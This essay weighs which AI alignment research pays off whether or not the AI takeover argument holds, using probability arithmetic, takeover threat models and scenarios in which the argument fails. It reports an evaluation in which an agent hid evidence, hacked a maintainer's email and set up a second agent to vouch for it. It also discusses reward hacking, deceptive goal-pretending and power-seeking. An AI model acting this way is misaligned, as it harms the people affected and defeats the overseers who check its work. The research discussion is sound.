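# Choosing alignment research that pays off whether or not the AI takeover argument holds

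## What does the takeover argument claim, and what would it mean for research to pay off either way?

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Some of it concerns the chatbots and coding agents that people already use, and some concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Many researchers entered the field because they worried that AI systems much more capable than people might pursue goals of their own and take control of the world from humans. Informed people disagree sharply about whether this worry is right, and they are unlikely to agree before researchers, their employers and their funders have to decide what to work on. A project that would be extremely useful if the worry is right may be of little use if it is wrong, so some people look for research that would do substantial good in either case.

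### The five premises

The reasoning behind the worry, the takeover argument for short, exists in many versions. Five premises do most of the work:

1. People will build AI systems far more capable than people are.
2. These systems will act as unified agents with long-range goals.
3. Their goals will differ from ours.
4. Power helps with almost any goal, so the systems will seek it.
5. Systems this capable could defeat human resistance.

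If all five hold, highly capable AI systems would probably end up in control and humans would not.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published an early version of the argument in 2008. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the standard version of the premise about power in a 2012 paper, "The superintelligent will", and made the broader argument in a book two years later. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split the argument into six premises so that readers could assign a probability to each. He revised his own estimate in 2022.

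The premise about capability rests on the idea that human ability is far below the upper limit. Neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, as Carlsmith notes, while a modern computer's clock runs about ten million times faster, and a computer does not have to fit inside a skull. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of the takeover argument co-written by Yudkowsky, adds that programs for the board game Go went within a year from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest.

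One reason to expect such systems to be agents is that companies want agents, because they are useful. MIRI's deeper reason is that solving problems over a long horizon is practically the same thing as pursuing a goal. A system that keeps a project on course through a year of surprises behaves as if it had a goal, whatever goes on inside it.

The premise about goals comes from the way developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the method, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, both regard it as a stopgap because it rewards high scores, which are only a proxy for real help. The problem grows when a system has options that its training didn't include. *If anyone builds it, everyone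 will plausibly be fine*, a critical reply to the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that disaster is nearly certain, fairly restates this part of their case. An AI system in control of military technology could replace its users with puppets that praise it. Training never included that option, so no reward could have discouraged it.

Bostrom argues that an agent that plans well has a reason to seek power whatever its goal, because money, computing capacity and freedom from interference are useful for nearly any end. Carlsmith explains why this matters with a comparison to nuclear accidents. Contamination from a melted reactor is hard to clean up, but it doesn't resist removal, whereas a power-seeking system would work against the people trying to stop it, possibly with more skill than they have.

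According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with goals control what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would have as little effect as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A takeover in this sense need not kill everyone, though Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the earlier ones, so the probability of the whole chain is a product. For the five premises above:

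P(takeover by this route) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1–2) × P(4 given 1–3) × P(5 given 1–4)

Because the argument multiplies probabilities, modest disagreements about each factor become very large disagreements about the conclusion. With five factors, 98 per cent for each gives about 90 per cent overall, 80 per cent gives 33 per cent, and 55 per cent gives 5 per cent. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his six premises and got roughly 5 per cent by 2070. He called the figure highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent.

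### Soundness, and why the choice cannot wait for it

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, but an unsound argument may still have a true conclusion. For example, the takeover argument's premise about unified agents could be false, and people could still lose control of their AI systems in some other way. Showing that the argument is unsound would therefore remove one reason to expect a takeover, but it wouldn't show that advanced AI is safe.

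The argument's premises are best read as claims about what will happen if nobody does much more about the problem than they are doing already. Suppose alignment research succeeds and the goals of advanced systems match ours. If the premises were flat predictions, the one about goals would be false and the argument would have been unsound all along, even though the research itself made the premise false. Several of the people who have put numbers on the danger attach a similar condition to their estimates.

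A "world" here means one way things might really be. For example, the takeover argument is sound in one world, fails in another because alignment is easy, and fails in a third because institutions keep working. A researcher does not know which world is the actual one.

Researchers may not find out in time whether the takeover argument holds. Carlsmith chose the date 2070 partly because many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. But only a takeover would fully confirm them, and alignment research could help nobody after that. The claims may also never be fully refuted. Years of good behaviour from AI systems would be encouraging, but a system with some strategic sense and goals that conflict with ours would also behave well for as long as it stood to lose by misbehaving. Waiting doesn't avoid the problem, because, as Carlsmith remarks, actions often express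 bets about the future even when nobody has made an explicit forecast. A funder who holds back money until the evidence improves is acting as if the danger were distant.

### Opinion in late 2026

In November 2026 Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI and had just joined its board, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", and meaningful risk within six to twelve months. Field reports that Hinton conceded at the same event that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is closer than he had ever believed, and that we do not know how to keep it under control. In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview from the following week (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk of takeover over the next year nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers go at full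 speed without precautions that would slow them down. His estimate rests on a guess that superintelligence has about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slows down.

Numbers like these had reached the general public two months earlier. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe the surge of attention after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from the AI company Anthropic over the danger of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him and put the odds of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger considers current risks low, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists his figure with Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent for extinction, Elon Musk's "as high as 20%", and the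 25 per cent that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives to things going "really, really badly".

MIRI's research leadership gives a much higher estimate than any of these, putting the chance of extinction at more than 90 per cent unless governments respond soon and aggressively. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that a takeover is plausible but finds that the considerations behind such confidence are consistent with any probability between 10 and 90 per cent.

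An average of these figures would mean very little because they estimate different things. Christiano's is for a takeover within a year, and Hubinger's is for extinction within ten years. Amodei's covers more than one kind of bad outcome, and MIRI's holds only if governments do not act. The figures are also less precise than they look. Inside a laboratory, as Axios observes, "10 per cent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, which is different from the failure rate of an aircraft part.

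Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give no number because they dispute the assumptions behind such numbers. They agree that advanced AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations can change will limit its effects more than capability will. They see alignment as one defence among many and want to put society's resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence, at the centre. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, two of them had already objected to treating AI as though it were a separate species. Their doubts apply most to the premises about unified agents and human resistance.

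Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that the popular claims about superintelligence combine a view of where AI is heading with a view of how fast and how far it will go. The five premises contain no dates, so a person could accept all of them, expect the process to take forty years, and think Christiano's three-year warning is badly mistaken. For someone choosing a research topic, this difference over timing matters nearly as much as the dispute over the premises, because it determines how long a project has to produce results.

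### What counts as paying off

Research pays off, in the sense that matters here, when it has counterfactual value: things go better than they would have gone without it. The gain may come in two forms. A project may lower the chance of a catastrophe, or it may prevent the ordinary harms of AI systems that nobody expects to take over anything, such as a coding agent that deletes a customer's data and conceals the fact. For a given world one can write

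value = Δp × C + h

where Δp is the fall in the probability of catastrophe that the project brings about, C the harm a catastrophe would do, and h the ordinary harm the project averts. If the takeover argument is unsound, Δp need not be zero, because there are other ways for AI to bring about a disaster. Robust research makes this sum substantial in every world that the chooser takes seriously. (The word has another use in machine learning, for models that cope with unusual inputs, which is a separate matter.) Specialised research does most or all of its good in one kind of world.

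It is hard to compare a piece of research with what would have happened anyway. Suppose a company sells a coding agent that sometimes fakes its test results. Customers will complain, and the company will assign engineers to fix the problem. If an outside researcher finds a fix two months before those engineers would have, the researcher's contribution is getting the fix two months sooner, however good it is. The engineers' work is an example of default effort, which is safety work that companies and governments would do anyway for commercial, legal or reputational reasons.

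Much also depends on alignment difficulty, meaning how much work it would take to build advanced systems that reliably do what their developers and users intend. Near the easy end of the range, today's ordinary training methods would carry over to systems with far wider powers, which *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* finds at least plausible. Near the hard end, Bensinger and colleagues expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding. In between, a few more years of good work would be enough. Anthropic has divided the whole range into three scenarios for its own planning. Whether the takeover argument as a whole holds does not settle how hard alignment is, because alignment could be very hard and a takeover could still fail if the AI systems lacked the means to defeat human resistance.

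Decision analysts speak of deep uncertainty when the parties to a decision cannot agree on the probabilities, on the model of how actions lead to outcomes, or on how to value the outcomes. People disagree about all three in the case of AI takeover. Their probability estimates range from a few per cent to more than 90. Christiano disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues about the model, specifically whether highly capable AI would overwhelm institutions or be slowed by them. The valuation is also open to argument. Carlsmith treats the claim that human disempowerment would be a catastrophe as a separate premise, and he does not assume that it is always good for humans to keep power.

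### Who is choosing

The best choice depends on who makes it. A single researcher has one career and a particular training, and can work seriously on only one or two problems at a time. If those problems turn out not to matter, most of the effort is lost. A laboratory has many researchers and direct access to its own models, but it also has products to sell, and some of what it calls safety research is default effort. A funder can spread grants over projects that would never all be useful in the same world, and can accept that many will fail. The field as a whole should therefore be ready for several worlds, but this does not mean that every researcher should do robust work.

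A researcher with a doctorate in mathematics might be choosing between two offers. The first is to work on the theory of idealised agents, predicting what a perfectly rational system with fixed goals would do if, for example, its operators tried to switch it off or change those goals. The second is to build methods for detecting when models score highly on tests without doing the task.

There is plenty of material for the second. Christiano's example in Toronto came from an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the code's human maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid the evidence, hacked the maintainer's email and, Field reports, set up a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request. The agent was pursuing a task people had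 given it, so the episode does not establish that AI systems will have long-range goals of their own. But nobody on either side of the dispute would want such conduct to go unnoticed, and a good detector would be worth having even if every premise about takeover were false.

The theory looks worse in that case, because its theorems may describe nothing that anyone builds if advanced systems never come to resemble idealised agents. If they do, the theory could look better than the detector, because a system capable enough to recognise a test may also be capable enough to fool the detector. Patel reports that Christiano expects fixing such cheating and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The laboratories also have their own reason to do this work, since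 their customers dislike being cheated. Before accepting the second offer because it is useful either way, the mathematician would need some idea of how much of the work the laboratories will do regardless, and how long the methods will keep working if the takeover argument is sound.

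## If the argument fails, what dangers remain and what research do they call for?

A method for catching AI systems that cheat would still be useful if the takeover argument failed, but how useful depends on which of the argument's five premises is false. A world where AI systems never become unified agents has different dangers from one where they do and obey whoever owns them. Research that is valuable in one world may be close to useless in another.

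### Counting the risk outside the argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to count a danger that lies outside an argument. Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might threaten humanity. When a safety report gives a probability of disaster, they point out, the figure holds only if the report's own argument is sound. The full probability has a second term:

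P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe given sound) + P(unsound) × P(catastrophe given unsound)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The total chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. A statistical model that Ord and colleagues cite suggests that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones.

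The formula works equally well for an argument that predicts a catastrophe. Imagine someone who gives the takeover argument a 0.2 chance of being sound, and gives catastrophe a 0.5 chance if it is. (The second figure is well below 1 because people may do more about the problem than they are doing now.) If the argument is unsound, this person still sees a 0.03 chance of an AI catastrophe of some other kind. The figures are only illustrative:

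0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.100 + 0.024 = 0.124

About a fifth of the total risk, 0.024 out of 0.124, lies in worlds where the argument fails. The share is this large only because the imagined person doubts the argument. Ord and colleagues note that this part of the total hardly matters when an argument is probably sound and implies a fairly high risk. Someone who gave the argument a 0.8 probability of being sound would get a total of 0.406, with about 1.5 per cent of it coming from worlds where the argument fails. Doubt raises very low estimates, as in the collider case, but it lowers high ones, so a person who starts from 50 per cent here ends up near 12.

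The figure of 0.03 is the hardest to defend, because it averages over worlds that have little in common. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sort these worlds by how humanity survives. The science of AI might stall, or people might ban further progress. If progress continues, powerful systems might have goals that give them no reason to destroy us, or we might reliably detect and disable any that do have a reason. Any one of these is enough for survival. But their definition of survival allows for a takeover in which AI systems hold political control over humanity, provided that people keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

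In the first two of these stories, the takeover argument's premise about capability is false. According to Cappelen and colleagues, a scientific stall would require us to do very little, but they doubt it will happen, given the talent and money going into AI. A ban would need worldwide agreement, and they suggest using AI accidents to build support for one. Neither would make AI safe. Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues at length that AI could threaten humanity's existence without being superintelligent or even as capable as a human. The other premises can fail too, and each failure leaves its own dangers.

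### If AI systems are not unified agents

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, presses this doubt hardest. A system has reason to seek control of nearly everything if it always does whatever scores best on one fixed ranking of outcomes, but a system can push towards a result without working that way. She imagines a house-tidying robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It would tidy reliably without ever looking for a strange new way to do so. Companies do want agents, which is a premise of the takeover argument. But if relentless pursuit of a goal is as destructive as its proponents claim, even milder forms will make bad products, and buyers will prefer systems that keep to their role. For example, an AI system working for Walmart would forecast demand and plan strategy, but it would not build nanotechnology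 to manipulate customers' brains.

There is some experimental support for this. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that repeats, as when a model always picks the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. The errors of a system competently pursuing the wrong goal would be mostly bias. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained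 small models to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making these models bigger reduced bias faster than variance, so the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

This is good evidence about 2025 models on tasks with a clear right answer, but weaker evidence about takeover. Incoherence is measured as a share of total error, so a model can make fewer errors of both kinds and still count as more incoherent, and one rare but consistent error could matter more than a thousand scattered ones. The tasks also came with objectives that matched what people wanted. Where the training objective is wrong, Hägele and colleagues worry that bias would dominate as models improve. Customers also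 pay for reliability, so developers try to reduce variance, and averaging over repeated attempts already shrinks it in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. If developers succeed, the remaining error is bias. This strengthens the case for MIRI's view that a system able to keep a long project on course is, for practical purposes, pursuing a goal. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue more broadly that Grace's objections either already have answers or disappear once the takeover argument is stated slightly differently.

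If the doubt is still right, the remaining danger is accidents, some of which could be very large. Averaging over attempts doesn't help once an agent has wired the money or shut down the pump, so research on correcting errors before an action becomes irreversible would matter a great deal. So would work on reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) and on badly specified goals, which Hägele and colleagues think their results make relatively more important. The theory of idealised agents would lose most of its value.

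### If alignment comes easily

Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile. If we leave out a single component, such as our dislike of boredom, the future that best satisfies the rest might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that people leave things out when they list their values from memory, as a child drawing a face may forget the nose. A model trained on many photographs of faces learns to include the nose. If models learn values as well as they learn faces, their values will be close to ours, which may be good enough, since humans also differ from one another.

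A commenter on Grace's essay pointed out an obvious disanalogy. Anyone can see at a glance that a generated face is wrong, but testing whether a system has understood our values is much harder. Grace allows that training might produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended goals, in which case its real goals could be almost anything. Cappelen and colleagues raise a different difficulty. They expect powerful systems to come into conflict with us because resources are scarce and because we plan to control them, and both reasons apply even if the systems have learned nothing bizarre.

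In an interview from around 2020, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah put the chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe at about 90 per cent, even without extra work by people motivated by the long-term future. He was optimistic mainly because he expected problems to show up early in weaker systems and researchers to fix them, since nobody wants a misaligned AI. He was much more worried about a world where progress came in a sudden jump, and put the chance of doom there at 70 per cent, though with far less confidence in that number. He thought that he and the pessimists probably disagreed about whether researchers would solve the problems or apply patches that stop working on stronger systems.

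Those figures are out of date. In the same newsletter, Christiano estimated that AI risk would reduce the future's expected value by about 10 per cent and thought that concerted effort could halve that loss, and he is clearly more alarmed today. But Shah's reasoning has held up better than his numbers. In the scenario he describes, alignment is easy partly because people look for failures while those failures still do little damage. Research that exposes problems early would therefore help bring that scenario about.

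A system that does what its user intends will also help users who intend harm. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, give the example of an attacker who uses AI to trick a company's employees by email, asking first for a summary of somebody's public posts and then for a persuasive message. Neither request is malicious in itself, and the model has no information about whether the message is for marketing or for fraud. They conclude that the main defences against misuse, such as email filters and secure browsers, must lie outside the model.

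Obedience creates a larger problem when the user is a government. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, all of whom can refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a state whose AI-run security services head off protests and whose revenue no longer depends on its citizens' work. Each AI system in that state could be perfectly aligned with its operators. Alignment research would still need to address whose instructions a system should follow and when it should refuse them.

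### If no system gains a decisive advantage

Grace thinks human power comes from accumulated knowledge and from other people, so she objects to the many versions of the takeover argument that compare AI's advantage over us with our own advantage over other animals. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI system somewhat cleverer than any human would still have to buy or borrow what society has built up, and people might refuse to pay it, employ it or trust it. She adds that the whole takeover argument could be made about corporations, which are powerful and pursue goals that differ from ours, yet nobody expects them to exterminate us.

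This is mainly a reason to doubt that a single system would win quickly. A large population of AI systems could accumulate and share knowledge as a society does, probably faster, and Grace accepts that such systems might take power in the long run. Cappelen and colleagues, answering their critics, consider a span of thousands of years and doubt that humans could deter vastly more powerful systems for that long. For someone choosing research now, even a delay of a few decades would be valuable, because it would give people time to learn from smaller failures.

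A world of many AI systems with none in charge has dangers that no single developer can remove. Critch describes one in a scenario called the Production Web, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes among its forecasts. In it, companies hand their management to AI systems and trade mostly with other automated companies. The network grows too fast and becomes too complicated for anyone to steer, and it eventually uses up resources that people need to live. Aligning each system with its owners would not prevent this, because each system already does what its owners ask.

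In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline, as in the usual takeover story. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes a collapse. In her illustration, set in 2040, years of deepfakes, surveillance, insecure household devices and job losses have reduced trust and wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer believe official information, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

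Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. That is a good reason to expect a shock to spread, but a weaker reason to think recovery would be impossible, since most of the systems the pandemic disrupted did recover. Her accumulative hypothesis is more convincing in the milder form she also offers, in which the resulting catastrophe need not be existential.

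Either form changes the research agenda. Kasirzadeh wants research on how social harms compound to get as much attention as research on superintelligence, and she proposes monitors in separate sectors that share warning signs, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise treats gradual loss of control as a process with many agents and no single defining event, and concludes that much of the protection has to come from how society absorbs AI. The most relevant topic for alignment researchers is how individually well-behaved systems affect one another.

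### If adoption is slow and people keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities may keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that capability turns into power by itself. Before a new method can affect the world, somebody has to build a product and many people have to change how they work, and that change takes decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners rebuilt the factory floor around it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but this came to between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but later missed two-thirds of cases. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

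On this view, people will keep control of AI because uncontrolled systems are bad for business. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. The methods of control are mostly familiar from other kinds of engineering: audits, monitoring, automatic shutoffs, and giving each system access only to what its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI in these ways.

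Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that we do not know whether the true risk is zero but could find out through research. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurement settled the matter. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war is different, because it reflects how events might unfold, and more observation would not remove much of the uncertainty. Calling misalignment speculative therefore doesn't imply that the risk is small, and it gives us a reason to study the assumptions behind the takeover argument.

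The paperclip robot fails its early tests because it misunderstands what people want, but a system that behaves well whenever it is tested would pass them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a system's internals, so much depends on how well that examination works. Slow adoption also doesn't protect anyone from a system that does damage before it is adopted, as the Claude agent did when it hacked a software maintainer's email during an evaluation. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, and rivalry between armies may well override the kind of caution they see in hospitals.

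In the world Narayanan and Kapoor describe, the remaining harms come from people using AI for their own ends: inequality, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance, concentrated power, and the decay of trust and the free press. They think these harms roughly match Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks but are unlikely to be existential, and they object that her scenario still relies on malicious actors such as cyberattackers. They treat alignment research as one of several sources of control methods, and single out work on building agents that are less prone to exploiting a badly specified objective, but they place more hope in society's resilience.

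### If people give control away

Kulveit and colleagues expect disaster even if AI progress is gradual and no AI system seeks power. They argue that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well largely because they cannot run without human participation. Wages make up about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI does the work more cheaply, workers no longer receive most of the income, and businesses have less reason to produce what workers want. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to voters.

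Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state redistribute the gains would only shift the burden, because citizens who live on state payments lose the leverage that taxpayers have, and the state gains leverage over them. In the milder version of the outcome, people stay rich but decide very little, while in the severe version they cannot afford land, energy or food even though the economy is growing fast.

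Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about whether competition hurts careful firms or careless ones. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose to companies that don't. Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo is ahead while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they also acknowledge that social media companies neglected safety and prospered, partly because social harms are hard to trace back to a product. A slow loss of human influence is much more like the harms of social media than like a car crash, so the market is unlikely to correct it.

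*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) observes that the gradual stories all assume that technological progress continues without interruption while humans lose their influence. This assumption may be their weak point. A society in the condition Kasirzadeh describes, with failing power grids and spreading wars, might not be able to keep improving its AI systems. The objection is weaker against a future in which the economy is booming but no longer depends on people.

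Anyone persuaded by this danger should put the chance of catastrophe in worlds where the takeover argument fails higher than 0.03. At 0.10, the earlier sum becomes 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.18, and 44 per cent of the risk comes from those worlds. But ordinary alignment research cannot address much of that share. Kulveit and colleagues state that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that aligning individual systems is not sufficient. They call for ways to measure human influence, such as AI's share of national income or the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also call for research on "ecosystem alignment", meaning how a whole society of people and machines could keep serving human interests. One of their proposals, AI delegates that bargain on people's behalf, does need alignment in the usual sense, because the delegates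 would have to represent people faithfully.

These worlds can overlap. For example, AI might be easy to align and slow to spread, and people might hand over control anyway. The table includes two more accumulative harms from *The AI Risk Spectrum*: value lock-in, where one set of values becomes permanent, and enfeeblement, where people lose the ability to manage without AI.

| How the argument fails | Harms that remain | Research that still matters |
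|---|---|---|
| Capabilities stall, or a ban holds | Accidents and misuse involving systems not much stronger than today's | Reliability, detection of cheating, study of accidents |
| Systems are not unified agents | Large accidents from inconsistent behaviour; badly specified objectives | Reward hacking, goal specification, error correction before irreversible actions |
| Alignment comes easily | Misuse, concentrated power, value lock-in | Early exposure of failures; whose instructions a system should follow and when it should refuse |
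| No system gains a decisive advantage | Failures among many interacting systems; accumulated damage that ends in collapse | Interactions between systems, warning signs shared across sectors |
| Adoption is slow and people keep control | Inequality, job losses, surveillance, loss of trust | Auditing and monitoring, agents less prone to exploiting their objectives |
| People give control away gradually | Loss of economic and political influence, enfeeblement | Measures of human influence, faithful AI delegates, ecosystem alignment |

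## How much is a piece of research worth when nobody knows how hard alignment is?

Research on reward hacking would still matter if AI systems were not unified agents. But how much good another year of it would do also depends on how much work the problem needs, which nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. Simple arithmetic can still give a rough value for the extra year and show when a project that helps in several worlds is a better choice than one aimed at a single world.

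### A problem of unknown difficulty

In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a model for problems whose difficulty nobody can estimate, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. His Global Priorities Project paper, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, gives each problem a difficulty D. The problem stays completely unsolved until people have put D units of effort into it, and then it is completely solved. For research, a convenient unit is the researcher-year, one person's work for one year.

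Cotton-Barratt considers people so unsure of D that they would put no more than about a 30 per cent chance on any tenfold range, such as 1,000 to 10,000. They think D is about as likely to lie between 1,000 and 2,000 as between 100,000 and 200,000. Their probability distribution is roughly flat on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same space. The model makes it exactly flat between x, the least effort that might be enough, and y, the most that might be needed.

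The chance of success then follows from measuring lengths on that scale. The whole range has length ln(y/x), where ln is the natural logarithm. Once people have spent z units of effort, they have covered a length of ln(z/x), and the chance that they have passed D is the fraction covered:

P(solved by z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

The chance that one more unit makes the difference is the slope of this curve. The slope of ln z is 1/z, so

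marginal chance = 1 / (z × ln(y/x))

Suppose, for illustration, that alignment needs somewhere between 1,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, and that researchers will have spent 20,000 by the time they need the answer. The chance of success is ln(20)/ln(1,000), or 3.0/6.9, which is 43 per cent. One more researcher-year adds 1/(20,000 × 6.9) to that chance, so it decides the outcome about once in 138,000 times. The extra year matters only if alignment needs between 20,000 and 20,001 researcher-years. Nearly always, the problem is already solved by then or still far from solved.

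In this example, every doubling of effort adds about ten percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 is as useful as going from 500,000 to a million, so an extra person does much more good on a neglected problem. The guess about the upper limit, y, matters less. If y were ten million instead of one million, the marginal chance would fall by only a quarter.

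Charity evaluators often judge a cause by its scale, neglectedness and tractability. The main practical lesson of Cotton-Barratt's *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) is that a guess about difficulty usually matters less than scale and neglectedness. In his formulas, scale and neglectedness affect the result in direct proportion, while the guess about difficulty enters through a logarithm and rarely changes the answer by more than a factor of ten. This holds only if the problem might turn out to be easy. Cotton-Barratt's counterexample is sending people to other stars, which might well be possible but certainly won't happen soon.

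### The deadline

If the takeover argument is sound, people have to solve alignment before anyone builds a system capable of taking control. So z in the formula is all the effort they will have put in by then, which may be much more than they have put in so far.

By one count, about 600 people were working on technical AI safety in 2025, and the number had been growing by about 21 per cent a year. The count is too low because it missed many people in universities and in China. Taken at face value, it implies about 3,500 researcher-years of work up to the end of 2025 and, if growth continues, about 20,000 by 2035. With a deadline at the end of 2028, the total would be only about 6,100. The chance of success would drop from 43 to 26 per cent, but each additional researcher-year would be more valuable, deciding the outcome about once in 42,000 times.

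This led Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, to suspect that people were doing too little about the possibility of AI arriving soon, by which he meant within 20 years. He compared that case with AI arriving in the 50 years after that, using estimates from a handful of colleagues. Their median view was that AI was only 0.22 times as likely to arrive soon as later. But they thought current work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and expected the later case to receive ten times as much work in total. The value of extra work on the early case, relative to the later one, was then

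0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

This assumes that work done now has no effect on how much work other people do. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work done now attracts more work and the effect keeps compounding. The result then depends on how much work each case has already received. His colleagues' median estimate was that the later case had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes work on the later case about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one. He expected the truth to be between the two results.

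After 11 years, the probabilities are out of date. One of the eight people he asked put the ratio at 1.7 instead of 0.22. That answer was extreme in 2015, but it looks moderate now that Christiano sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. With 1.7 and the other inputs unchanged, the two results become 25.5 and 5.1, and both favour the early case.

Many problems have no deadline. If the takeover argument fails because alignment is easy, researchers will probably solve the remaining difficulties sooner or later, and extra work only brings the solution forward. Cotton-Barratt's example of this kind is fusion. Suppose the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion research, a working reactor would bring benefits of $1,000 billion a year, and there is an even chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times today's. An extra dollar brings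 success forward by one five-billionth of a year, and his formula puts its expected benefit at

(1,000 / 5) × 0.5 / ln(100) = $22

Estimating the value of a method for detecting AI systems that cheat would take two calculations. The value depends on whether the method is ready in time if the takeover argument is sound, and on how many months of undetected cheating it prevents if the argument fails.

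### Where the model can go wrong

The model assumes that a solution exists. A reader of Cotton-Barratt's post asked how long one should expect to practise the levitation charm from the Harry Potter books before it works. Cotton-Barratt replied that if the problem is soluble with probability p, the value of working on it is p times what it would otherwise be.

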